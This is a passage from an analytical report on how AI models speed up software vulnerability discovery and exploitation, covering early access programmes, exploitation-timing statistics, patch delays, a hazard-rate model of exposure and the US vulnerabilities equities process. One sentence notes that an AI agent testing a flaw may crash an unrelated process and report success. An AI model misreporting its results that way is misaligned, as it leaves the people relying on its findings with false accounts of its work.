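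Harm from open models is difficult to measure. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, he saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. But attackers can run GLM-5.3 privately, and few victims could tell which model the attackers had used. Five weeks is also a short time to plan, carry out and investigate an attack.

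### Governments and offensive firms with early access

The table of head starts depends on two uncertain assumptions: that the people admitted first were defenders, and that attackers had to wait for open weights. Axios reported that the organisations admitted by June included governments as well as companies, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly due to join them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*. A government that scans open-source code to protect its own networks will also find flaws in its rivals' networks. It could report them, or put them through an equities process and keep some secret.

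Anthropic's rules since October are meant to prevent the most obvious abuse. Government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the system has approved each test. Anthropic normally keeps records of what programme members do, but organisations already exempt from its data retention can use the models for internal work without such records being kept. Commercial testing firms can also get permission for up to 75 approved users each to develop exploits. These firms may well hire from the same small pool of people as the exploit trade, so what their staff learn about a model could reach that trade.

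Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government, which therefore has a say in who may study attacks on power grids and payment systems. US agencies are also among the largest buyers of exploits, so a foreign defender might reasonably wonder whether those agencies have to apply and wait like other applicants.

Hostile states may not have waited for GLM-5.3 either. The Chinese security company 360 said in June that its system, Tulongfeng, had matched Mythos by combining AI models with security data and automated tools, Reuters reported. If that is true and Chinese state hackers could use Tulongfeng, Glasswing's first members were ahead of them by two or three months instead of five. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China may well have private models that are "really, really good". The measured gaps leave out any model that outsiders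 have not tested.

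## Whether knowledge of a flaw becomes a fix in time

Glasswing's first members could search their code with a Mythos model almost five months before anyone could download an open model of similar strength. That lead protects people only if software makers fix the flaws and customers install the fixes before attackers find the flaws. In 2026, AI sped up the search for flaws much more than the work that follows. Security companies published several figures that year on how quickly attackers exploit flaws, and some seem to contradict each other because they count different things.

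### From a report to a released fix

Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real before anyone fixes it. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, explains why AI has made this quicker for only some flaws. An AI agent that suspects a memory error can run the program and see whether it crashes. Czarniak calls this a binary oracle because the answer is yes or no.

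Much business software fails without crashing, for example by showing one customer another customer's records. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the company meant to allow, which may not be written down. When a test gives no clear result, an AI agent can't tell whether it imagined the flaw or built the test badly. It may also crash an unrelated process and report success. Giving the agent the company's design documents helps only partly, because many are out of date. People still have to settle these cases, and Czarniak warns that models produce findings much faster than engineers can check them.

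Anthropic's queue shows how much can pile up at this stage. The company said in May that Claude had made 23,019 findings. In his half-year report for VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) could trace only 126 of them to an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list that numbers known flaws. Anthropic had left more than 150 findings unpublished past its own disclosure deadline. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws to the projects concerned, which was progress but still less than a quarter of the May total.

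AI helps more with writing the fix. The finalists in DARPA's contest fixed most of the planted flaws they found. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The kernel's developers patched those flaws while sorting through a flood of duplicate reports.

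Microsoft's monthly updates show how many fixes a rich company can release when it searches its own code with AI. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the July update fixed a record 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. The count doesn't show when the flaws were found or whether attackers knew of them. Customers install the fixes as one package, so installing 622 doesn't take three times the work of installing 206. But a larger package changes more code, so it is more likely to break something, and cautious customers will want to test it for longer.

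### What the counts of attacks measure

Garrity also checked whether attackers were using flaws that AI had found. He combined his list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from researchers at Berkeley, for a total of 1,061. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, compared with a rate of 1.4 percent for all flaws in the first half of 2026. He concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others.

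The two rates aren't quite comparable, though. The 1.4 percent comes from dividing the 495 flaws attackers were first seen using in those six months by the number published in the same period, which works out at about 35,000. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year, while the AI-found flaws were nearly all recent, so attackers had had little time to use them. Roughly 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, or about 0.6 percent of 35,000. On that basis, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as other new ones, though some of the 14 attacks may have come after the first month.

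Fourteen is also a small number, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, allowing for chance alone. CyberScoop adds that the big AI search programmes ran for only part of the half-year, since Glasswing started in April and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak in May.

Google's figures for January 2025 to August 2026 give a reason to expect more attacks on AI-found flaws. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google rated 58 percent of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39 percent as low, compared with 28 and 69 percent of other flaws.

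About 3 percent of the flaws in each group got the higher ratings, so the most dangerous flaws did not make up a larger share of AI's finds. Google attributes the difference in the middle of the scale largely to researchers pointing their agents mostly at important infrastructure. It also thinks public data undercounts AI's finds, because the CVE catalogue has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry.

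The same study found that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, and the rest, N-days, rose from about 2.5 to about 7. Without August, which had 22 zero-days, the 2026 zero-day average would be a little over 9 a month, hardly more than in 2025. One month is too little to show whether the stronger open models of that summer had begun to have an effect.

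Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, and VulnCheck counted 495 in six. Google's total covers only flaws that were disclosed and exploited in the period, while VulnCheck includes flaws of any age if there is new evidence of attacks. VulnCheck also collects reports from many more sources. A third of its 495 flaws were in systems for running websites, a large share of them in WordPress plugins.

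### How 80 days and minus 7 days can both be right

VulnCheck reported that the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus 7 days, meaning that attacks began a week before the fix came out. These figures seem to disagree about whether defenders had almost three months to respond or no time at all.

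The main difference is the kind of average. VulnCheck's figure is a median, although some news reports called it an average, and Mandiant's is a mean. Suppose attackers use ten flaws. They start on two of them 355 days before the fix and on the other eight 80 days after it. The median is 80 days, and the mean is

(2 × −355 + 8 × 80) ÷ 10 = −7 days

A few zero-days that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull the mean time from patch to exploitation below zero, even if most attacks come months after the fix. A mean of minus 7 days therefore can't show how often attackers exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, though Czarniak writes that they often do.

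The two companies also count from different dates, VulnCheck from the day a flaw's CVE entry appears and Mandiant from the day the maker releases a fix. They cover different periods too, since Mandiant based its report on attacks it investigated during 2025, before Mythos or GLM-5.2 existed.

Google's estimate of the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 in 2024 and minus 7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Faster attackers probably explain some of the long fall. But once the mean is negative, it also falls when a zero-day stays secret for longer or when investigators trace an old attack further back, and either could explain the drop from minus 1 to minus 7.

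A breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's report, shows what lies behind the median.

| First evidence of an attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 days to a year after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

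About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, against 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, and Garrity describes early exploitation as steady. That total includes flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, and the table shows that this group shrank while the rest grew. In six months, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws in the month after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025. They used slightly fewer flaws before publication than in an average half of 2025.

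VulnCheck's data, like Google's, therefore show that the growth came mostly from published flaws. AI making it quicker to build exploits from public information could explain this, but so could a half-year with many badly flawed WordPress plugins. There is no sign yet that attackers were using AI to start exploiting old published flaws, since first attacks on flaws more than a year old came at about the same rate as before.

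### Finding a flaw from its fix

Attackers can compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, then attack machines that still run the old version. Building an exploit this way used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Companies and criminals both automated this work in 2026, as the PaperCut exploits and the exploit_agent server showed.

Open-source projects have an extra problem because they usually publish a fix before users can install it. Developers post the proposed change first so that others can review it and automated tests can run. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer science professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described posting a fix for a library that handles web traffic. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for the flaw. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, reports that the probes matched the bug's exact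 pattern. Willison (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that such a fix normally takes a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable.

Madhavapeddy suspected that automated tools were monitoring public code. That is plausible, but his evidence comes from a single server's logs. Bots constantly test websites for familiar types of flaw, including this one, so some of the probes might have arrived even without such monitoring. He did not report a successful break-in.

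More importantly for secrecy, Madhavapeddy also found that his own agents could locate the flaw before the fix was public "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). An attacker who overheard that a library had a certain kind of problem could presumably do the same. A stranger with only a rumour might need more attempts, since Madhavapeddy knew the code well and already knew that the flaw existed. But each attempt costs little, and Xint's experience with Chrome suggests that the cost is still falling.

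If a hint is enough to build an exploit, anyone who learns of a flaw during an embargo could be the source of the exploit, even without seeing the details. Madhavapeddy's case also adds to the lag, because attackers may be able to start work when a developer first discusses the flaw, and defenders only when the release comes out. Private development would hide the change, but volunteer projects would lose the public tests and reviewers that Josh Bressers says they depend on.

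Publishing a flaw carries a similar risk in commercial software. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust products that customers use to manage other computers remotely. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure in February, and five more within seven days. AI had helped defenders find the flaw first, as Glasswing is meant to do, but customers who took a week to install the fix were still exposed to attack by six groups. Google calls confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than a trend.

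Google's analysts said only that it was possible attackers were using AI to turn fixes into exploits faster. The number of disclosed flaws also doubled during 2026, which gave attackers more to choose from, so some of the growth in N-day attacks would probably have happened even if attackers had not become faster.

### How long customers take to install a fix

VulnCheck's table can be used to estimate roughly how often customers would have installed a fix before the first attack, assuming that a fix was available on the day each flaw became public and that the first recorded attack really was the first. Customers who installed every fix within a month would have been ahead of attackers on 304 of the 495 flaws, or 61 percent, compared with 62 percent in 2025. Those who installed fixes within a day would have been ahead on 77 percent, up from 71 percent. By this measure, taking a month to patch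 was about as risky in 2026 as in 2025, but patching within a day had become more worthwhile.

Attackers were already using the remaining 23 percent by the day of publication, so even immediate patching would have come too late to prevent the first attacks. For these flaws, the fix may not end the attack either. In September, Citrix fixed two zero-days in its NetScaler network appliances. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, advised customers to check for intruders before patching, because the patch might not remove someone already inside. Repair then includes searching the network, which can take far longer than installing the update.

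In 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tightened its rules for federal agencies with a directive that asks for some fixes within three days, depending on whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it does and whether the machine is exposed to the internet. Typical practice has been much slower. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of the exploited flaws in their internet-facing network equipment within the year, and took a median of 32 days. Security teams already knew attackers were using these flaws, so the figure for ordinary flaws is likely to be worse. The data also predate the increase in the number of fixes caused by AI.

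Attackers first used 148 flaws more than a year after the flaws were published, and 55 of those had been public for more than four years. Attackers would have little reason to build exploits for such flaws unless plenty of machines were still running the old software. Some of those machines can't be fixed because their makers no longer support them.

AI seems to have cut the time to find a flaw from months to hours in some cases, and to have made fixes much faster to write, but the wait for installation seems to have barely changed. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" of updates that they would need to install quickly across all their systems. If they install the larger number of fixes no faster than before, each new release gives attackers more published flaws to exploit.

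### Attacks that ordinary precautions would stop

The NCSC's account of real attacks is more encouraging than the evidence so far, which suggests that attackers with AI will soon be too fast for anyone who depends on patches. On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks with AI agents, but said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The NCSC named ARTEX as the tool getting most attention, and ARTEX was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

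Many of these weaknesses were not zero-days. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between two programs. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find them in minutes. An organisation can deal with both without waiting for a software maker. The agents are also easy to detect because they try everything, although the NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect.

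The finding covers only the attacks that the NCSC saw. It would miss a government using a secret flaw against a few chosen targets, or a criminal whose victims never noticed. "Preventable" also describes what organisations could have done. Most of the victims presumably knew the standard advice, and AI makes it riskier not to follow it. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has separately warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

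A week later the NCSC sounded more alarmed. Two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which testers had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC called this a significant step up and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. The November finding described attacks criminals had already carried out, mostly with public tools and cheaper models, while the December warning concerned what the best models could do. Based on the head starts measured earlier, attackers might have models that strong within months.

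Few organisations can patch everything within hours, so the advice to expose less may be more useful than the advice to patch quickly. A system that can't be reached from the internet is harder to attack through any flaw, including one that nobody has reported, and its owner can take longer to test a fix.

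## A worked estimate of the lag

Nobody has measured the lag directly, but the evidence on secrecy, access and patching gives a rough range for each of its parts. Adding these ranges gives a total of about three months to more than two years, depending on the flaw and on inputs that are partly guesses. The estimate is most useful for showing which guesses affect the total most.

### Three ways a secret ends

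Defenders can learn of a secret flaw when somebody else finds and reports it (rediscovery), when investigators catch an attacker using it (capture), or when the attacker's files become public (a leak). Each has its own hazard rate. If the three are independent, the rates add, because whichever happens first ends the secret:

mean exposure = 1 ÷ (rediscovery rate + capture rate + leak rate)

Half of the flaws become known within 0.693 times the mean.

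This estimate considers only rediscovery and starts from RAND's best-known figure, that outsiders find 5.7 percent of a stockpile in a year. Solving 1 − e^(−h) = 0.057 gives an annual hazard h of 0.059. At that rate, the mean exposure is 17 years, and half the flaws are known after about 12. The table shows how these times change if AI speeds up rediscovery 5 or 20 times. It also gives results for RAND's other hazard, 0.145, which better fits a newly found flaw in maintained software.

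| Speed-up from AI | Mean, from 0.059 | Half known after | Mean, from 0.145 | Half known after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 12 years | 6.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 times | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 17 months | 11 months |
| 20 times | 10 months | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |

The 5.7 percent starting point is uncertain. It is a median over many one-year windows, and Ablon and Bogart give it a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, which is larger than the median. Logan Brown of the exploit company Exodus Intelligence disagreed with RAND. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average life of an exploit closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. An average life of one year means a hazard of 1, so by his estimate exploits were already dying, before AI, almost as fast as in the first column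 of the bottom row.

### How large the speed-up might be

Public counts give only weak guidance on the speed-up. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. If secret flaws surfaced in proportion, the speed-up would be about 2. Reports of serious flaws at least ten years old, the closest public stand-in for a stockpile, rose 6- to 11-fold. A speed-up of 5 therefore looks reasonable for code that many people search.

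The hazard could be far higher in the most popular software. D'Antoine doesn't say how long the "brief window" in which a half-day keeps its value lasts, but if it averages a month, the hazard is 12 a year, about 200 times RAND's stockpile figure.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested how well AI models could find flaws in the core of Windows from compiled code alone. In the main experiment, the models found 58 of 228 already-fixed flaws. Across both experiments, they also found 146 flaws that still worked on a version nine months newer, but only 16 such flaws were found by more than one model. Longer searches would probably overlap more, but a secret Windows flaw in 2026 was still less likely than a Linux one to be found by outsiders using AI.

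The speed-up may also spread to software whose makers have no special access to AI. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied outside researchers who had worked only on the products of Project Glasswing's large members. After the programme began, these researchers reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

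### When the second finder is another attacker

RAND counted only flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article on the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, points out that this doesn't quite answer the critics of stockpiling. The count is still the right measure for estimating the lag, because defenders learn of a flaw only when someone reports it. But AI speeds up attackers' searches too. An attacker who finds a flaw that another attacker already holds tells nobody, so users face two attackers and defenders learn nothing.

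Suppose AI raises the rate at which anybody finds a particular flaw to 1.17 a year, the 20-times case. If every finder reports it, the mean exposure is 10 months. If only half do, the rate that matters falls to 0.59 and the mean exposure doubles to 20 months. In the meantime other attackers are finding the flaw as well:

extra attackers before the first report = attackers' finding rate ÷ defenders' finding rate

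If attackers and defenders find the flaw at equal rates, an average of one more attacker finds it before any defender does. If three quarters of finders report it, the average falls to one third.

A careless second attacker can still end the secret. If the newcomers attack so widely that investigators catch them within about a month, the mean exposure in the equal-rates example drops from 20 months back to 11, but only because the newcomers have attacked more people.

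Leaks need the same adjustment. Peter Williams stole eight exploits and sold them to a Russian broker, but the software makers learned nothing from this. The rediscovery and leak rates below therefore count only events that inform defenders.

### Three cases

The first case is a flaw in heavily scanned open-source code such as the Linux kernel, the second is a flaw in a hardened phone, and the third is a search technique that relies mainly on a strong AI model. Ranges are in brackets, and rates are per year.

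| Input | Open code | Hardened phone | Model-based technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery by defenders | 1.17 (0.29 to 12) | 0.29 (0.059 to 1.17) | does not apply |
| Capture | 1.1 (0.1 to 12) | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.1) | does not apply |
| Leak | 0.05 (0 to 0.2) | 0.05 (0 to 0.2) | does not apply |
| Wait for an equally good open model | none | none | 5.5 months (4 to 7) |
| Tooling | none | none | 2 months (0.5 to 4) |
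| Repair | 2 months (0.3 to 12) | 1 month (0.3 to 6) | 3 months (1 to 12) |
| **Estimated lag** | **7.2 months** | **15.3 months** | **10.5 months** |

For open code, the estimated exposure is 12 ÷ (1.17 + 1.1 + 0.05) = 5.2 months, followed by two months of repair. The three figures in brackets are the yearly rates of rediscovery, capture and leaks. The rediscovery rate assumes a 20-fold speed-up, and the leak rate, one chance in twenty a year, is a guess. The capture rate comes from an older estimate by Bilge and Dumitras, which *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) cites, that the average zero-day lasted about 320 days. That estimate covers only attacks that came to light, so the true capture rate is probably lower. The top of the range for the capture rate, 12 a year, matches Rescorla's assumption that heavily used flaws leak within a month.

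*Zero Day Attacks* also supplies the first half of the repair time, a mean of 34 days to fix a known zero-day, though the median is only 9. Customers then need about another month to install the fix, judging by Verizon's median for network equipment. They are exposed throughout, because the attacker in this model already has a working exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) suggests that this is common. In its data, the median flaw exploited in 2025 had an exploit by the day of disclosure, although its sources include collections of published exploit code as well as records of attacks.

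The phone case uses a speed-up of 5, since Apple and Google can search their own code with strong models but outsiders find it much harder. The capture rate of 0.5 is a guess, about half the rate for open code, and assumes that buyers of phone exploits use them sparingly. Phones mostly update themselves, so repair takes a month. The estimated lag is 12 ÷ (0.29 + 0.5 + 0.05) = 14.3 months, plus one month for repair, or 15.3 months in total.

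In the third case, an attacker might reach a restricted model early, through a stolen account or a state laboratory. Investigators who caught the attack would learn about the technique, but a defender without the model could not copy it. Once an equally good open model appears, every defender has the main thing needed to copy the technique, whether or not anyone has caught the attacker. The wait for that model sets an upper limit on exposure, and testers estimate it at 4 to 7 months. The tooling figure is a guess, and WorkOS needed almost four months to start running ARTEX on itself. Repair takes longer than for a single flaw because a new search method finds many flaws at once.

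### Which input matters most

The next table shows the lag in months when one input at a time changes from the worst end of its range to the best.

| Input | Open code | Hardened phone | Model-based technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | 10.3 to 2.9 | 20.7 to 8.0 | does not apply |
| Capture | 11.1 to 2.9 | 28.3 to 9.3 | does not apply |
| Leak | 7.3 to 6.9 | 16.2 to 13.1 | does not apply |
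| Wait for a model | does not apply | does not apply | 12 to 9 |
| Tooling | does not apply | does not apply | 12.5 to 9 |
| Repair | 17.2 to 5.5 | 20.3 to 14.6 | 19.5 to 8.5 |

For phones, capture moves the lag by 19 months, more than any other input. A wide range can reflect uncertainty about an input as much as its importance, but the result is still fairly clear. People who examine victims' phones for spyware may do more to shorten the lag than people who search the phone's code, and only a very large speed-up in rediscovery would change that.

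For open code, the lag and its main cause depend on how quickly the customer installs fixes. A customer who takes a year to install a fix has a lag of 17 months, most of it their own delay. One who installs fixes within days has a lag of five or six months, nearly all of it exposure, and would gain more from faster discovery.

In the third case, the lag changes by only three months across the whole measured range of the gap between open and closed models. Vetted access from the start makes a bigger difference, cutting the lag from 10.5 months to 5, because the defender doesn't have to wait for an open model. The limit doesn't hold if the attacker's model is private and better than anything on the market, because nobody outside knows how long an open model would take to match it.

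### When faster exposure stops helping

Exposing flaws faster has diminishing returns because repair takes the same time no matter how the defender learns of the flaw. If repair takes two months, the lag falls as follows.

| Total hazard per year | Exposure | Lag | Repair's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 26 months | 8% |
| 1 | 12 months | 14 months | 14% |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 25% |
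| 6 | 2 months | 4 months | 50% |
| 12 | 1 month | 3 months | 67% |
| 24 | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 80% |

Repair accounts for most of the lag once the total annual hazard exceeds 12 divided by the repair time in months. If repair takes two months, the threshold is 6 a year, about 100 times RAND's stockpile figure. For an organisation that takes a year, the threshold is 1 a year, which the open-code case already exceeds.

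The table overstates the benefit of faster discovery because it assumes that repair takes two months however many flaws arrive. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repair as a queue. The speed-up a team can absorb is its repair capacity divided by the rate at which genuine flaws already arrive. A team using 60 percent of its capacity falls behind for good once flaws arrive more than 1.67 times as fast as they do now.

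Delays grow well before that point. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time from report to fix is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). A team that can fix ten flaws a month takes about a week when six arrive, a month when nine arrive, and ten months when 9.9 arrive. For a team near its limit, the queue could add more exposure time than AI saves, unless the team reliably picks out the dangerous flaws to fix first. Faghani allows for some relief because some of the reports concern old flaws, which will eventually run out, though new code keeps adding others.

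He also uses the model to test dividing a company's network into sections so that intruders can't spread. He writes in his abstract that this can work better than faster repair in networks built around a few central hubs. But in his results for such a network, with discovery sped up eightfold, doubling repair capacity left a smaller backlog and less risk than dividing the network did.

Costs follow the same pattern. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates the cost of generating possible flaws from the costs of checking them, preparing fixes and reviewing those fixes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model produces 100 reports at $50 each. People paid $100 an hour spend three hours checking each report, then ten hours fixing and reviewing each of the 60 flaws that prove real. Each accepted fix would cost about $1,583, or $1,500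 if the model were free.

Some organisations are showing signs of strain. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. In mid-November, outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the US aviation regulator suggested that rushed patches were breaking systems. But the strain isn't universal. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues, and Mosk found that Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before while publishing more than twice as many. Neither result shows whether users installed the fixes.

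### Where the model goes wrong

The formula's worst fault is that it gives every flaw in a case the same hazard. Suppose that 80 percent of the flaws in a program are easy to find, with a hazard of 12 a year, and 20 percent are hard, with RAND's hazard of 0.059 a year. The average hazard is 9.6, so the formula gives a mean exposure of five weeks. The true mean is about three and a half years. Half the flaws are known after a month, but 19 percent are still secret after a year, and nearly all of those are the hard ones.

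Real flaws seem to vary this much. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, all ten models found certain flaws, and none found certain others, which were mostly in C. Any speed-up estimated from reported flaws mostly describes the easy ones, because the hard ones rarely reach a bug tracker, especially if attackers save the flaws that public models miss.

The average lifetime of a single flaw is also a poor guide to how long testers need to find every flaw in a product. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies weaknesses in AI systems, but its formula applies to any fixed list of flaws. If a product has 100 flaws and testers have at least a 10 percent chance of finding each one in any month, the average flaw lasts ten months at most. The formula guarantees 95 percent confidence that testers have found all 100 only after about 76 months,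 assuming programmers add no new flaws and never undo a fix.

The lag also does not measure harm, since two products with the same mean lag could suffer very different amounts of damage. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), an open flaw attracts more attackers the more it already has. If a few flaws take unusually long to find or patch, they can attract so much activity that the average number of exploits per flaw grows without limit.

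Hazards also change with each new model, and the three routes to exposure affect one another, because once someone captures an exploit, other people search the same code. A hint was enough for Anil Madhavapeddy's agents to find a flaw. People could do this before AI, and Ablon and Bogart noted that experienced exploit developers could find a flaw after hearing only which piece of code contained it. Because the routes interact, exposure to both defenders and other attackers happens sooner than the sum of the hazards suggests.

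### Comparison with published models

Other researchers have modelled the race between attackers and defenders, mostly with the same building blocks. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a defender must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, while an attacker must either detect the flaw and build an exploit or derive one from the released fix. Each step has a set probability of success per round, much like a hazard rate. The defender benefits from getting a stronger AI model first. If both sides get it at the same time, the defender does not benefit and can end up worse off, because it has more steps to complete.

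In the formula for extra attackers, if AI makes attackers and defenders both 20 times faster, the ratio of their rates stays the same, and just as many attackers find the flaw before the first report. The lag still shrinks, so a shorter lag does not by itself mean that defenders are winning. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar result. When AI makes the arrival, exploitation and repair of flaws four times faster, the typical number of open flaws doesn't change, but successful attacks happen more often. If only the attackers speed up, the number of open flaws grows substantially.

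Landolt and colleagues also assume that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got. They consider this cautious because it overstates the defender's strength, but it leaves out the secrecy that makes exposure so long. A panel of language models produced their estimates of what each side can do, so those estimates are no more reliable than the guesses above.

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. Its effect is similarly limited here, because repair time doesn't appear in the formula for extra attackers. A team that halves its repair time protects users sooner after the first report but doesn't affect the attackers who got there earlier.

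Mosk comes closest to testing any of this on real firms. He compared large Glasswing members with Chinese technology firms, which could not get access to the model. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it was published fell by about 70 percent at the Glasswing firms relative to the Chinese ones, and by about 60 percent relative to large firms elsewhere. He interprets this as defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

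That is plausible, but it is not evidence that secret flaws are being exposed sooner, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm publishes two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share falls by 60 percent. The study also covers only the first months of the programme. Even with a 20-fold speed-up, rediscovery would have exposed only about a quarter of attackers' secret flaws after three months, and exposing flaws that attackers had saved but never used would not change the number exploited. If Glasswing is depleting stockpiles, the number of zero-days that attackers use against its members' products should fall over the following year or two.

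## Policies that could shorten the lag

Governments own some of the stockpiles of secret flaws, so they can disclose those flaws without waiting for someone else to rediscover them. When an agency tells a software maker about a flaw it has been keeping, the maker can start on a fix that day. Other policies are aimed at the people who sell flaws, at software makers, or at the volunteers who maintain open-source code, and most of these shorten only one part of the lag.

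### Governments that hold flaws

The United States has the best-documented equities process. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, trace it to flaws so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker. Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House. The current rules date from November 2017, when Donald Trump's first administration published them as a charter. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* favours disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw goes through these steps:

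1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new to the government and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat, and recommends telling the maker or keeping quiet.
2. The NSA circulates the submission. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object.
3. If the agencies can't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board votes. Its members include the CIA, the FBI, and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. The board can move faster if attackers are already using the flaw, as Gizmodo noted.
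4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).
5. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public some other way.

The board can also choose an option between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. It can send out advice on blocking an attack without describing the flaw, which can protect people before any repair begins. It can limit how agencies use the flaw or inform the maker indirectly.

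Critics have found two large gaps. The first is that an agency can keep a flaw out of the normal vote, and report it only to the board's chair, if an agreement with a foreign partner or a private supplier forbids disclosure. Because governments usually buy exploits on exclusive terms, this exemption could cover much of what they buy. The second is that the charter is not a law. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson of the think tank New America said that any administration could change it "with the stroke of a pen". A Senate bill from May 2017 would have written the process into law, but Congress never passed it.

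There is little public evidence of how the process works. The NSA used to state that it disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it reviewed, a figure that Herr, Ablon and colleagues put in quotation marks in their slides for the 2017 Black Hat security conference. The figure covered only flaws that had reached the agency's internal review, and the agency did not reveal how long it had used them before disclosing them. The charter requires an annual public report, but the first yearly count became public only in early 2025. The journalist Kim Zetter reported then that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, and that ten of these had already been through the process in an earlier year. About a quarter of the disclosures therefore seem to have followed a repeat review, which is the best available evidence that repeat reviews matter. The government did not publish how many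 flaws it kept secret.

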